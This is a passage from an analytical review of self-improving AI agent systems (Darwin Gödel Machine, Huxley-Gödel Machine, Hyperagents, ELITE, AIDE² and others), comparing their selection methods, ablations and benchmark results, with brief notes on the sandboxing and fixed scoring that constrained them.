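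Zhang and colleagues also ran a search that scored agents only on Polyglot's Python exercises. The resulting agent did about as well on the other languages as an agent evolved on all of them, and much better than the starting agent.

### What the archive and self-modification each added

Three further versions of the system each changed one part of the loop. All of them ran for the same number of iterations.

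| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Fixed improver | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Archive, but the top scorer is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |

The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it was a weak baseline because it also lacked selection by score. Each working child replaced its parent regardless of score, so one bad edit became the starting point for everything after it. The version that always built on the top scorer gives a better estimate of what weaker parents contribute. It scored 10.3 points below the full system on SWE-bench and 8.0 points below it on Polyglot.

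In the fixed-improver version, the archive grew as usual, but the starting agent made every edit. If an evolved agent had a better editing tool, it could use the tool on benchmark tasks but not to produce its own children. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 points on Polyglot, compared with 24. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't require agents to modify themselves. The fixed improver made most of its progress early and then slowed, while the full system kept finding better agents.

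The remaining 11 and 10 points are the main evidence that self-modification helped. The gain on Polyglot is unlikely to be pure chance, since three runs of the full system there averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Zhang and colleagues do not report repeated runs of the fixed improver, or of any version on SWE-bench.

Both systems ran for the same number of iterations, but the full system cost about $22,000 on SWE-bench and the fixed improver about $10,000. Much of the difference arises because only children that can still edit code go on to the longer tests. About 41 of the full system's 80 children (51.3%) could do so, compared with 26 (32.5%) for the fixed improver. The full system therefore also had more working agents to choose from.

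The extra spending may be evidence for self-modification as well as a flaw in the comparison. If evolved agents break their children less often, they are better improvers in at least one respect, and some of the extra spending results from that. But the fixed improver could have run for roughly twice as many iterations for the same money. Its slowing progress suggests that it would not have caught up, though only a longer run could confirm this.

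### Does better coding mean better self-modification?

The DGM depends on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that changing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so one score can measure both abilities. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* goes further and says that better performance on coding challenges "means it has also gotten better at improving itself".

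The argument is plausible for carrying out a change, because an agent that can replace one passage without rewriting the whole file is less likely to damage the rest of the code, whether the file belongs to Django or to the agent. The higher share of working children fits this account. So does the result without an archive, where agents edited themselves but barely improved at coding. Only 32.5% of their children worked, the same share as with the fixed improver.

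Choosing a change is a different skill from implementing it. SWE-bench measures how well an agent repairs a fault described to it, but not how well it works out which new feature would improve the agent itself. In every generation, o1 supplied the ideas for improvements. Later generations could benefit from better execution and from a better agent to build on, but the method of choosing improvements stayed the same.

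A working child may also be no better than its parent. The selection formula uses the number of an agent's working children but not their scores, so an agent is no more likely to be selected for having produced good ones. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* a mismatch between coding agents' benchmark scores and their potential for self-improvement, and they built a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine based on this finding.

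In Zhang and colleagues' fixed-improver comparison, a changing improver led to a better final agent than an unchanging one. But the two versions also built up different archives over the run, so the comparison doesn't separate the later agents' skill from the advantage of having better parents to edit. A direct test of the improvers would have the starting and final agents carry out the same proposals on the same code, but Zhang and colleagues did not run one. The comparison also doesn't show whether improvers kept getting better from one generation to the next, or whether one early gain, such as the replacement command, accounts for most of the difference.

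### What the agent could not change

Zhang and colleagues released code that separates the agent from the program that runs the search. The agent could rewrite its main file, tools and helper functions, but it could not change how the outer program chose parents, which children the archive kept, or the benchmark tasks and their scoring. Zhang and colleagues fixed the search process because their computing budget was limited. They warn that evolving it too could take exponentially more computing to reach the same gains, since each search rule would need its own long run to test whether it worked. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* notes that a later system, Hyperagents, made the modification procedure editable.

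Agents also ran in isolated environments with strict time limits, and people monitored the code changes. The archive recorded every agent's ancestry, so people could trace an unwanted change to the edit that introduced it.

The base model's weights also stayed fixed. In principle, an agent that can write any program could rewrite a training script and produce a new model, but Zhang and colleagues left that for future work because of the computing it would need. Their transfer test showed the effect of this limit. When they replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 50.0% to 59.5% without further search. No agent had reached that score in the 80 iterations with the older model.

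## Selecting for the ability to improve: successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine chose parent agents largely by their benchmark scores, assuming that a better coder is also better at improving itself. But an agent's score may not predict how good its descendants will be. A high-scoring agent may have tangled code that later edits keep breaking, while a lower-scoring agent with simpler code may be easy to extend. Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine either look for a better measure of an agent's potential or try to improve how agents make changes.

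### STOP: an improver that rewrites itself

An earlier system had this problem. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program called the seed improver. It takes a piece of code and a scoring function, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the highest-scoring one. They then gave the improver its own source code to improve.

To do that, they needed a score for improvers. They used the average quality of the solutions that an improver I produces on ordinary tasks:

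û(I) = average of u(I(u, s)) over the tasks

Here s is a task's starting solution and u is the function that scores solutions. In each round, the current improver works on itself:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁)

So û measures only how well an improver improves other programs. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can get better at this without getting better at writing the next improver.

The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string's label depends on whether it has an odd number of ones in certain hidden positions, and some labels are wrong. The program has to predict the labels of new strings. Over successive rounds, the average result on new puzzles rose with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5, with which only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. Results also fell with Mixtral, an open model, though more gradually.

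Selecting by starting score would have picked the wrong model. The seed improver scored 65% with GPT-3.5 and 61% with GPT-4, mainly because GPT-4 wrote more ambitious solutions that timed out. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas for a better improver but implemented them badly. One of its strategies replaced bits of text at random, which did little harm to a short puzzle solution but damaged the improver's longer code.

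GPT-4's improvers used several known search methods, including genetic algorithms and beam search, which keeps the best few attempts and extends each of them. Zelikman and colleagues tested one of the better improvers, unchanged, on five new tasks, and it beat the seed improver on all five. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a logic problem called 3SAT, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a version of the quadratic assignment problem.

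This is good evidence that the loop can produce a better improver of other programs, although the improver tested was not a typical result. It doesn't show that the new improver was better at producing its own successor. STOP also keeps only one improver at a time, so it has no archive to return to after a bad round. Zelikman and colleagues do not call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes.

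### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging agents by their descendants

Wang and colleagues built the Huxley-Gödel Machine to pick parents by what their descendants achieve. The name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who used "clade" to mean an ancestor and all its descendants.

An agent's clade metaproductivity is the score that the best agent in its clade can be expected to reach by the end of the search. Nobody can know this during the search, so the system estimates it from the tests so far:

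estimate = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade

In this made-up family tree, agents A and B are both children of the starting agent, and each has two children of its own:

| Agent | Own tests passed | Clade's tests passed | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 of 20 (65%) | 27 of 60 | 45% |
| A1 (from A) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| A2 (from A) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 6 of 20 | 30% |
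| B | 9 of 20 (45%) | 33 of 60 | 55% |
| B1 (from B) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| B2 (from B) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 20 | 60% |

A has the best score but looks like the wrong parent, because both of its children did much worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would still pick A about twice as often as B, since it uses the number of children each has but not their scores.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses Thompson sampling, a standard way to choose between uncertain options. It draws a random number for each agent, usually close to the agent's estimate, and builds on the agent with the highest draw. The draw varies less when the agent's clade has taken more tests. Early in a search, B's draw would beat A's about six times in seven, and B1's or B2's draw would often beat both.

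The estimate has two weaknesses. Until a new agent has children, its estimate is just its own score, so the original problem remains. The estimate also measures how high a clade scores rather than how much it improves. If an agent scored 70% and all its children scored 68%, its estimate would be higher than any in the table, even though its line had stopped improving.

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with the exact value of clade metaproductivity could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that searching for proofs uses no resources, and that every self-modification uses the same amount. The result is a reason to choose this measure, but it doesn't guarantee good decisions when the measure is only roughly estimated.

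The system also separates testing agents from creating them. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each working child a large batch of tests straight away. The Huxley-Gödel Machine runs one test at a time and tests promising agents more often. It creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

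#### How well the measure predicts

To check for a mismatch, Wang and colleagues recorded the best score among each agent's descendants in finished searches. They then calculated the correlation between each system's selection measure and that score. For their own measure, they left out the branch containing the best descendant, because otherwise the measure would have included the score it was meant to predict. The comparison included SICA, a similar self-improving coding agent.

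| System | SWE-bench, weighted by tests | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted by tests | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score carries only a little information about its descendants. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for about 8% of the variation in the best descendant's score, and 0.78 accounts for about 60%. The clade measure did better in every column, though its lead in the unweighted SWE-bench figures is small.

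The gains in final performance were modest. Each system started from the same agent and had a limit of 800 tests:

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks (%) | Processor-hours | Polyglot (%) | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | – | 20.3 | – |
| SICA | 50.0 | Did not finish | 25.4 | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

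The Huxley-Gödel Machine beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by two tasks on SWE-bench. It used less than half as much processor time on SWE-bench and about a seventh as much on Polyglot, but much of that reduction probably comes from better scheduling, which starts a new test or edit as soon as a processor is free. SICA, which doesn't use clades, was also much faster than the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot.

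In a longer run of 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the agent's score rose from 53.2% to 61.4% with GPT-5 mini. Wang and colleagues then tried the best agent on SWE-bench Lite tasks that the search had not used. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent, and did about the same as SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent that solved 39.6% using the same model. The search had therefore produced a generally better coding agent.

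The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a later system, built by other researchers, that also scores an agent by its whole subtree, to give credit for edits that don't raise the score immediately. But choosing better parents is an improvement to the outer program, which people wrote. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the later agents were better at editing than the earlier ones.

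### Hyperagents: making the improver editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure generated the ideas for improvements, so the agents could get better at carrying out changes but not at choosing them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent and a meta agent. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent improves the program by editing it. Because the meta agent is part of the program, it can also rewrite itself.

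The first meta agent was simple. It was told to modify any part of the code, and it could see earlier test results and the number of rounds remaining. Later versions could change their prompts, tools, memory and control flow. The base model, tasks, evaluator and number of rounds stayed fixed, as did the rule for picking parents, except in a preliminary experiment.

On Polyglot, the new system did no better than the Darwin Gödel Machine, scoring 26.7% on the full benchmark against 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues expected the benefit to appear outside coding, where skill at the task does not necessarily help an agent edit itself. They used two such tasks, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing a reward function, the formula that scores a robot's behavior during training, for a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, agents wrote reward functions for walking.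 In the final test, they had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

| Version | Papers predicted correctly (%) | Robot score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people to these tasks | 59 | 0.348 |
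| Full Hyperagents | 71 | 0.372 |

The scores are medians of five runs, except for the starting agent's. The zeros for paper review make the gain look larger than it is. A coin toss would get about half the papers right, but the starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format. The adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is a better comparison, and the full system's lead over it was not statistically significant. The evolved improver did roughly as well as one that people had customized by hand.

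#### Testing the improver in a new domain

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing whether an agent has improved by comparing its updated and frozen versions on held-out tasks under matched conditions. Zhang and colleagues ran a closely similar test of the ability to improve agents. They took hyperagents evolved on paper review and robotics and had them build an agent for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems.

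To choose which hyperagents to transfer, they calculated how much each one's descendants had improved on it. The formula was

G = average of (descendant's score − agent's score) × 0.6ᵈ

where d is the number of generations between the two. An improvement two generations later therefore counts for 0.36 of its size. Unlike the Huxley-Gödel Machine's estimate, this formula measures gains and not just high scores. In the family tree above, it would give A −0.18 and B +0.09, although Zhang and colleagues considered only agents with at least three descendants.

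Each improver then had 50 attempts to produce a better grading agent, and it could not change itself during the test. The researchers picked the best agent on one set of problems and measured its gain on another. They also transferred the two parts of the hyperagent separately:

| Transferred from earlier runs | Gain in each of five runs (points) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 1, 0, 0, 13 | 0 |
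| Task agent only | 56, 10, 0, 0, 19 | 10 |
| Improver only | 66, 63, 57, 55, 62 | 62 |
| Both | 63, 63, 60, 54, 63 | 63 |

The first and third rows come close to the direct test of an improver because they had the same task agent, number of attempts and test problems, and differed only in the improver. The worst of the five evolved improvers gained 55 points, while the original improver's best run gained 13. Agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had a median gain of zero on the same transfer.

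This is the strongest evidence so far that an evolutionary loop can produce a better improver, but the size of the gain should be interpreted cautiously. The starting task agent again scored zero because of its answer format, so part of the gain came from the evolved improvers fixing the format, which the original improver usually failed to do. They must have done more than that, because the best agents came close to the 67% scored by a human-designed grader. The test gave each improver the same number of attempts but did not control how much compute each attempt used, so the evolved improvers may have used the model more.

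The evolved improvers kept records of scores across generations and wrote notes for later rounds. According to one note, generation 55 had judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, and generation 64 was more balanced. A later version overcorrected and accepted 94% of papers, and another note contained a diagnosis of the mistake and stricter rules for rejection. Such records and notes are useful for many tasks, which would explain why the improvers transferred.

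In a further test, the hyperagents kept modifying themselves for 200 rounds on the grading task. Those that started from earlier runs reached 64% and those that started from scratch reached 61%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The transferred improvers had already reached 63% in 50 attempts without changing themselves. They evidently gave the search a head start, but this test doesn't show that they raised the final result. Zhang and colleagues say that their experiments do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

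### The Mendel Gödel Machine: giving the improver better evidence

The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines usually base an edit on one agent's failure at one task, which can make it hard to tell whether the agent has a general fault or the task was unusual. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule for picking agents and adds two mutation operators that compare results already in the archive.

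Reaction-norm mutation compares one agent's attempts at two tasks. If the agent failed both because it never ran the project's tests, for example, the fault is probably in the agent. Cross-lineage hybridization compares two agents' attempts at the same task. If one succeeded, the other studies how and adapts the approach to its own code, without copying the first agent's code. The system favors tasks that at least one agent has already failed, so that it can make these comparisons more often.

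Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified model in which a task fails when any part of the agent that it needs is faulty. The chance that an edit fixes a fault is

s × (faulty parts / suspected parts)

where s is the chance of repairing a faulty part once the editor has picked it. Suppose a failed task depends on ten parts, one of them faulty, and s is 60%. The chance of a fix is 6%. If another failed task shares only three of those parts, including the faulty one, the chance rises to 20%. This works only if the same fault caused both failures. If it didn't, the comparison can point the editor to the wrong place.

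In the main experiment, the Huxley and Mendel versions each ran 200 tests and created 24 agents with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. The two versions took about the same time.

| Evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent (%) | Huxley (%) | Mendel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Same 60 tasks | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Polyglot | Same subset | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
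| Polyglot | SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |

The lead on SWE-bench Verified is only three tasks, but on Polyglot it is large. The Polyglot agent also did better on two benchmarks that the search had not used. The agents evolved on SWE-bench Verified kept their advantage when run with other models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the starting agent scored 45%, the Huxley agent 70% and the Mendel agent 75%.

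The contribution of each new operator is less clear. Without reaction-norm mutation, the Polyglot score fell from 93.2% to 79.7%. Without cross-lineage hybridization, it fell to 74.6%, slightly below the Huxley version, which has neither operator. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their budget allowed few repeated runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

The comparison supports the claim that better evidence leads to better edits. However, as with GEPA, the improver got better mainly because people designed improvements to it, in this case new operators that the loop can't change.

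### Evaluation-free self-improvement: choosing changes without scores

ELITE, the system from Ren and colleagues that improved a coding agent without using task scores, relies on the model's judgment of code. Each generation has five steps:

1. The model reads the agent's code and a history of earlier changes, then proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific limitation.
2. It implements each proposal in a separate copy of the same parent.
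3. Automatic checks reject copies that don't run or that changed code they were not allowed to touch.
4. The model compares the remaining copies, decides which features work well together, and writes them into one new agent.
5. The new agent replaces the parent if it passes stricter checks. Otherwise the parent stays.

For example, one copy could read a command's full output, and another reported whether the command had succeeded. ELITE put both features into the next agent, whereas a loop that kept only one copy would have lost one of them.

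Ren and colleagues compared the three systems using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Darwin and Huxley versions used scores on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches. No system used the other two benchmarks until its search had finished.

| System | SWE-bench Pro (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Polyglot (%) | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 43.2 | $45 |
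| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 4.9 | $8 |

The two systems that used scores gained more than 26 points on the tasks they had practiced on and almost nothing elsewhere. ELITE gained nearly as much on those tasks and also improved on the others. A variant of ELITE that tested all seven copies and kept the highest scorer also appeared to overfit, reaching 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but only 62.0% on Polyglot. That variant was run only once. The Darwin and Huxley versions transferred better in their developers' own experiments, so using scores does not always cause this much overfitting.

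The gains do not clearly show that ELITE's improver got better. In one run, the starting agent made the first accepted change, which raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, about four fifths of the total gain. Four more accepted changes, two of which lowered the score, brought it to 86.7%. In a separate test with a different scaffold and Claude Opus 5.5, the gains came later. The score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after one accepted change, 80.0% after three and 83.3% after six. Differences in how hard the remaining improvements were could explain either pattern, and Ren and colleagues did not compare early and late agents as improvers from the same starting point.

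#### Is this still blind search?

ELITE's proposals were better than blind edits, which would mostly have broken a working program. In the round that led to the first accepted change in the run above, six of the seven copies scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, up from 60.0%, before any selection by score. The model's v must therefore have been well above 0, on the scale from 0 for ignorance to 1 for full expertise.

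It was also well below 1. The seventh copy scored 3.3%, and some later changes that looked good to the model made the agent worse. When Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks, the final agent scored 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro and 45.3% on Polyglot, both below the starting agent.

ELITE is therefore better described as a search guided by the model's knowledge than as a blind search. The model selects which features to combine in the next agent, but the procedure doesn't require it to predict what that agent will make possible several generations later.

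### What the systems changed and tested

| System | What it can change | How it selects | Evidence about the improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver's code | Keeps the improver that produces the best solutions to ordinary tasks | With GPT-4, one evolved improver beat the original on five new tasks; with weaker models, results got worse |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The coding agent's code | Favors agents whose whole clade scores well | Clade scores predicted the best descendant better than an agent's own score; no direct test of the improver |
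| Hyperagents | The code of both the task agent and the improver | Favors high scorers with few working children | Evolved improvers did far better than the original in a new domain; no significant advantage after 200 rounds of further self-modification |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The coding agent's code | Same rule as the Huxley-Gödel Machine | Comparing past attempts led to better agents, but people designed the comparisons |
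| ELITE | The coding agent's code | The model combines compatible changes, and automatic checks reject broken agents | Large gains without scores, mostly from the first accepted change in one run; no direct test of the improver |

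## AIDE²: one research agent rewriting another for eight days

AIDE² scores agents on AI research, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors mostly scored them on fixing bugs and writing short programs. One agent rewrites another's code, runs the new version on research tasks, and keeps it if it beats every earlier version. Weco AI, which announced AIDE² in July 2026, has a commercial interest in the result because it sells software that optimizes code through automated experiments. It raised $8 million in seed funding in 2025, according to a profile by AI Engineer.

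### AIDE: a tree of candidate programs

AIDE, short for AI-Driven Exploration, is an earlier Weco agent that writes machine-learning programs. As Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) explain in *AIDE*, it stores every program in a tree, linked to the program it came from. At each step, a fixed rule picks one of three operations:

- **Draft:** write a new program from scratch, until the tree has enough starting points.
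- **Debug:** repair a program that crashed, up to a limited number of tries.
- **Improve:** make a single change to a promising program, usually the best one, so that the next score shows what that change did.

In early tests on 16 competitions from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo beat 51% of human competitors on average. A person using ChatGPT with the same model beat 41%.

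OpenAI then tested AIDE on MLE-Bench, a larger set of Kaggle competitions. With GPT-4o, AIDE earned a medal in 8.7% of them, and the general coding agent OpenHands earned one in 4.4%. Switching AIDE from GPT-4o to o1-preview raised its rate to 16.9%. A better scaffold and a better model each roughly doubled the medal rate, so the scaffold was a reasonable thing to evolve.

### Autoresearch: one file and no tree

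Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, is a much simpler loop with three main files. The first, which stays fixed, prepares the data and measures the results. The second contains a small language model and all its training code, and the agent may change anything in it. The third holds the agent's instructions, which a person writes and revises.

Each experiment trains the model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts text it was not trained on. The agent keeps the change if the score improves, and otherwise undoes it and tries another. The fixed time limit makes very different designs comparable, but it favors changes that help early in training over ones whose benefits appear later.

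Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, which then trained 11% faster. This test reduces the risk that the improvements were flukes, but the larger model was still fairly small, so the result is only weak evidence about full-scale training.

Autoresearch improves a training script, but the agent and its procedure stay as people wrote them. AIDE² runs a second loop that changes the procedure.

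### Two loops and two sets of scores

The fullest account of AIDE² comes from five Weco researchers, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. The inner agent starts each task with working code and a budget in dollars, which pays for both its model and its experiments. It edits the code, sees a public score for each version, and returns one version when the money runs out. The system then scores that version on private data. The agent's grade is

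g(a) = average private score of the programs that agent a returns

The tasks involve training models, solving optimization puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving the scaffolds of other agents.

| | Inner loop | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| What it edits | The code for one task | The inner agent's code, including its prompts, memory and search policy |
| Scores the agent sees | Public scores | The grades of earlier agents |
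| Model | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| How it chooses what to keep | By a rule that the outer agent can rewrite | By a fixed rule: the highest grade wins |

Hiding the private scores favors agents that judge their own work well. Suppose an inner agent has written two programs, one that scores 0.90 in public and 0.70 in private, and another that scores 0.85 and 0.80. An agent that returns the program with the higher public score gets the lower grade. Srikanth and colleagues found that about a quarter of the working rewrites they rejected had beaten the current best agent on public scores. A loop without private scores could have accepted them.

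The outer agent was Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years. It did not change during the run. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each round edits the last accepted version. But in the equations for the learner x and the improver φ, only x changed. In this, the run resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed-improver version, except that here the product is itself a research agent.

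### Ninety-nine proposals, seven kept

The unattended run lasted eight days. The outer agent made 99 proposals, and the loop accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the production agent's 0.749. In two further runs, the loop accepted two and four proposals.

The seven accepted changes raised the grade by an average of about 0.011 each. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, so some of the seven may have been accepted partly by luck. Accepting a change by mistake matters more in AIDE² than in a loop with an archive of parents, because AIDE² always edits the current best agent.

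Several rejected proposals would have given the inner agent methods that other systems use. Island populations lowered the grade by 0.021, and majority votes among solutions by at least 0.031. Passing the results of later programs back to their ancestors, an idea close to the Huxley-Gödel Machine's clades, came within 0.004 of the best agent's grade. These results count only against the versions of the methods that the outer agent wrote.

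### What the final agent did differently

The starting agent, AIDE₀, was a simplified AIDE that always built on its highest-scoring program. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, labels its programs with one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite", and divides its effort among them. It usually picks a strategy with UCB1, a standard rule that adds a bonus for neglected options:

average score + √(2 ln N / n)

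where N is the total number of tries and n is the number for that strategy. Suppose one strategy has averaged 0.70 over 40 tries and another 0.60 over 10. Their values are about 1.14 and 1.48, so the agent tries the second. Every five steps, it also takes its best program and continues it under a different strategy, in case the current one has stalled.

The second large change was to memory. AIDE₀ put its whole history into each prompt, and some of its runs stopped when the history no longer fit in the model's context window. AIDE₈₅ uses a short summary instead, which also includes up to three recurring error messages if at least 15% of its programs have failed. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 times smaller than AIDE₀'s on MLE-Bench and about 50 times smaller on two other benchmarks. Smaller prompts cost less, so a fixed budget covers more experiments.

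One new rule was meant to stop the agent from returning a program with a lucky high score, but it never changed the agent's choice in the held-out runs. Another addition fixed one task's scoring script, which had crashed when a single test case failed. The fix was legitimate, but it changed the evaluation rather than the agent and may account for part of the rise in the grade. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that the evolved agents are hard to interpret and say they do not know which parts produce the gains.

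### Results on unseen tasks

Because the outer loop selected agents by their private scores, Srikanth and colleagues needed a separate test, for which they used four benchmarks that were not part of the run. ALE-Bench uses optimization problems from programming contests, and FML-Bench uses real machine-learning research code. On WeatherBench 2, the agents had to improve the core of a physics-based weather forecasting program. The table gives averages with standard errors.

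| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ (start) | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| AIDE₈₅ (final) | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Production agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

Both evolved agents clearly beat the starting agent on ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. The weather result is striking because none of the tasks in the run involved physics. Each evolved agent found the same family of changes in all three attempts, while AIDE₀ and the production agent each came close at most once. However, this result comes from a single task with three attempts per agent.

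The comparison with two years of engineering is less clear. AIDE₈₅ leads the production agent by a wide margin on ALE-Bench, but the production agent was a weak baseline there, doing no better than the simplified starting agent. On MLE-Bench, AIDE₈₅'s lead is only about one standard error, and on FML-Bench the two are nearly tied. Every agent had 100 steps on FML-Bench, whereas the other three benchmarks limited spending. Part of AIDE₈₅'s advantage may therefore come from its cheaper steps, which are a real gain in efficiency but not necessarily a sign of better ideas.

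The evolved scaffold also helped other models. On ALE-Bench, with $20 per attempt, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in AIDE₈₅, while Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored 1,796 in AIDE₀. But AIDE₈₅ made no clear difference to Fable 5's results on MLE-Bench. On a separate set of chip-programming tasks, the share of false speedups also fell from 55% to 32%.

### Weco's four levels

Weco published a scale of recursive self-improvement a few days before it announced AIDE². icompaas' *RSI Lab*, a web page about self-improvement loops, quotes the definitions:

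| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 0: Delegation | The system runs the whole research loop, but improves itself more slowly than people would |
| 1: Net positive | The system improves itself more efficiently than people improve the same system by hand |
| 2: Ignition | A new version is better at making improvements than the version before it |
| 3: Inflection | Gains grow from one generation to the next, even with fixed effort |

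Weco claims that AIDE² reaches Level 1, which requires a fair human baseline, several successive improvements, gains on a range of benchmarks and fixed budgets. The run meets the last three criteria reasonably well. The human baseline is the weak point, because "eight days against two years" leaves out how much the run depended on the engineers' earlier work. The loop started from a version of AIDE that people had designed, and the production agent wrote every proposal. A production agent also has to work with existing products and infrastructure, so its engineers were probably not working only to raise benchmark scores. Srikanth and colleagues do not compare the cost of the run with that of the engineers' work.

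Weco does not claim to have reached Level 2, which requires the direct test of an improver, or Level 3, which corresponds to r above 1 in the earlier example of successive gains. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) quotes Weco's July report as saying that "we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system".

A system doesn't have to reach Level 1 to reach Level 2, because Level 1 compares it with people and Level 2 compares it with its own predecessor. Weco judges that Hyperagents is probably at Level 0, yet its evolved improvers did far better than its original improver in a new domain. That result is closer to Level 2 evidence than anything AIDE² has produced.

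### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues tested for Level 2 by putting AIDE₄₇ in the outer loop and comparing it with the production agent in the same role. Each had three runs of 50 steps to improve the same inner agent, which was also AIDE₄₇.

The average final grades were almost identical, at 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ in charge and 0.782 with the production agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent. AIDE₄₇ may be the faster improver, but Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. They say more runs would be prohibitively expensive.

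The final grades could also be similar because few improvements were left to find. Speed might be the more informative measure, but measuring it would require many more runs.

The test also did not put AIDE₀ in the outer loop, so it can't show whether the first 47 steps made the agent a better improver. AIDE₄₇ may have improved a great deal in that role and only caught up with the production agent, or AIDE₀ may already have been about as good.

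### Outside assessments

Nobody outside Weco appears to have repeated the run. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a review of influential papers, treats the eight-day run as a documented result but leaves open whether such gains keep compounding beyond limited benchmarks.

The closest independent result is *SoL-Pi* (Han, 2026), which describes automated research loops that search for better agent scaffolds in many environments. Four changes survived selection, including one that compresses the agent's context, much as AIDE₈₅ does. On 51 tasks, the resulting scaffold performed about as well as an existing one, Pi, with 45% to 49% fewer tokens and about a third less spending on the model. This supports the narrower finding that automated search can make agents cheaper to run, but SoL-Pi did not replicate AIDE² or its ignition test.

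## Do these loops work without planning?

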